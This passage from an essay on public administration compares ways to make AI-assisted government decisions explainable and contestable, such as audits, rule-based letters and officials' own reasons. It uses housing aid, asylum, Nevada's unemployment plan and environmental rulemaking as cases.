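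Pasquale also exempts decisions that are both simple and low-stakes, such as issuing a red-light camera ticket or an online fishing license, provided that people can appeal to a human reasonably soon. Refusing housing aid would not qualify, even under a simple rule, because the claimant could lose a home.

### Build the explanation from the rule

The housing-aid rule is simple enough for ordinary code to apply. A language model could read the payslips and the lease, then record an income figure and a finding on residence, citing the lines it relied on. An ordinary program would compare the income with the limit, combine the result with the finding on residence and issue the decision. It would also produce the letter, which would list every condition the claimant had failed and leave out the model's own narrative.

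This explanation is faithful by design for the step from findings to decision, because the calculation that decides the claim also supplies the reasons. The same findings always produce the same letter. Arunkumar's results also support working from a computed list of reasons. A similar argument applies to statistical models. Caputo cites an article by Cynthia Rudin whose title urges people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box ones.

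However, the program accepts whatever findings the model gives it. If the postcode leads the model to read irregular payslips as 1,950 a month when a neutral reading would be 1,750, the program will correctly report that 1,950 is over the limit. The letter will apply the rule correctly to the wrong income, and its precision may make it more convincing than a paragraph of prose. Many rules also contain terms, such as a "suitable" home, that code cannot apply without someone's judgment.

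Dividing the task at least narrows down where the remaining errors can occur. An official can compare one income figure with the payslips much faster than evaluate a long trace, and the agency can remove the address before the model sees the payslips. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, suggest adapting legal methods of interpretation that limit which sources a decision-maker may consult. In the housing case, the model that calculates income would see only evidence of income. An employer's name might still reveal the neighborhood, so the agency would have to test for that too. If the documents support more than one figure, an official would have to choose one.

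### The three housing-aid patterns

The approaches perform very differently on the three files in the housing-aid example. In the first column of results, the claimant fails both conditions, and each letter cites only one.

| Approach | Letters cite one of two valid grounds | Findings contradict each other | Postcode tips the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit the results | Accepts the correct refusal but misses the incomplete letter | Misses it unless someone decides the file again and disagrees | Misses it on reruns, but can catch it by comparing matched files |
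| Test the reasons | Accepts the letters as compatible | Catches it if every run records both findings | Catches it if someone changes the postcode |
| Officials form their own reasons | Catches the omission if the official checks both conditions | Resolves it if the official reads the evidence | Can prevent it if the official decides first |
| Build from the rule | Lists both grounds every time | Catches it if the model reads the file again | Misses it unless the model can't infer the address |

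The rule-based letter is the most useful one for the claimant who fails both conditions, because it shows that they need to address both. Testing the reasons by changing one ground at a time could mislead the agency, because the refusal would stand after each change.

When the findings contradict each other, a single run of the rule-based system will produce a confidently worded letter based on one set of them. The system's advantage is that, after a rerun, software can detect the contradiction by comparing two income figures instead of interpreting two paragraphs. But someone still has to read the payslips and the lease to determine which finding is right.

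A demand for stable reasons is least useful for detecting the postcode's effect, because all ten letters give the same reasons. An outcome audit may do better, and it doesn't require anyone to read the letters. If the effect is widespread, refusal rates for claimants with irregular payslips will differ between areas. Those areas may differ in other ways, so the auditors would need matched files to confirm that the postcode is the cause. An official who decides independently may spare one claimant from the effect, but the agency won't learn that the model treats some addresses differently unless someone compares the official's findings with the model's.

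### Which approach suits which kind of decision?

Housing aid decisions fall into a category Caputo describes as high-volume and low-discretion, in which officials apply fairly definite criteria to individual cases. Regular audits and rules written in code suit such decisions well, because the agency can spread the cost over 100,000 claims and neither adds much delay. Claimants still have a strong interest in contesting a refusal, because a decision that is routine for the agency can be very important to them.

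The agency can limit the staff time needed by requiring officials to form their own reasons only for refusals. At half an hour each, 40,000 refusals would take 20,000 hours, or roughly 12 full-time staff. The agency could immediately pay the claims that the system grants, so most people entitled to aid would not have to wait. It would still have to check a sample of those claims, since nobody appeals a mistaken grant.

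If an audit finds a fault, the volume of decisions complicates the remedy. Caputo notes that setting aside everything a flawed system decided could leave huge numbers of people without a settled decision, including many whom the flaw didn't affect. A court could instead send the matter back to the agency while leaving the decisions in force, though systematic wrongful refusals might require setting them aside. With a log of model versions and saved findings, the housing agency could reopen only the refusals that involved irregular payslips.

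Asylum claims and contested dismissals are different because the result may depend on whether the decision-maker believes a witness. No program can derive that judgment from a rule, and an auditor may find few comparable cases. The argument for having officials give their own reasons is strongest here. Testing the model's reasons is also more practical, because there are fewer files and each one justifies more staff time. For the highest-stakes decisions, Caputo suggests that officials should have to write an affirmative justification, not just accept or reject the model's output.

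Nevada's plan for unemployment benefits shows how cost pressures can reduce scrutiny of the reasons for a decision. According to Pasquale, the state intends to use a Google AI service that drafts recommendations from hearing transcripts and evidence, which would cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee would then sign or revise the draft. In five minutes, a referee could read the recommendation but hardly check it against the hearing. Experts quoted in press reports also warned that a court might be unable to correct a mistake, because it cannot substitute its judgment for the referee's.

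Delay harms claimants too. Someone with no income may reasonably prefer a quick decision with a small risk of error to a better one months later. An agency could issue quick grants and reserve the longer hearing for cases it expects to refuse, though this works only where the evidence for a grant is clear. If a minister has too many cases to consider personally, Pasquale favours appointing more decision-makers or having parliament distribute the duty more widely. That protects the claimant's interest in a real hearing but costs the public more.

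In rulemaking, an agency has no existing rule from which to derive the explanation, and often no series of similar decisions to audit, as with Coglianese's ozone standard. Checking whether a model's reasons are stable can still help with research. If ten runs recommend the same limit, but five rely on harm to children and five on harm to crops, the staff know which evidence to examine. But ten matching rationales would not give the agency a reason to adopt the limit. The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI’s Overconfidence* notes that the Administrative Procedure Act directs courts to reject decisions that rest on hunches.

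Officials have to supply the reasons here because many rules involve a choice between values, such as how much economic cost to accept for cleaner air. Caputo warns of "values laundering", in which an AI system's apparent neutrality hides such a choice. The drawback is the time this takes. In Caputo's account, changing one number in the US standard for fine soot took three years, drew 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page preamble. A model could group the comments by issue, so that officials could answer each substantial objection once and in their own words.

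People who contest a regulation, unlike a refused claimant, need to know which assumptions the result depends on, such as the value the agency places on preventing a death. Caputo suggests that AI could show legislators how the conclusion changes under different assumptions. If the agency published the same kind of analysis, critics could test its reasoning whether a person or a model had written the first draft.
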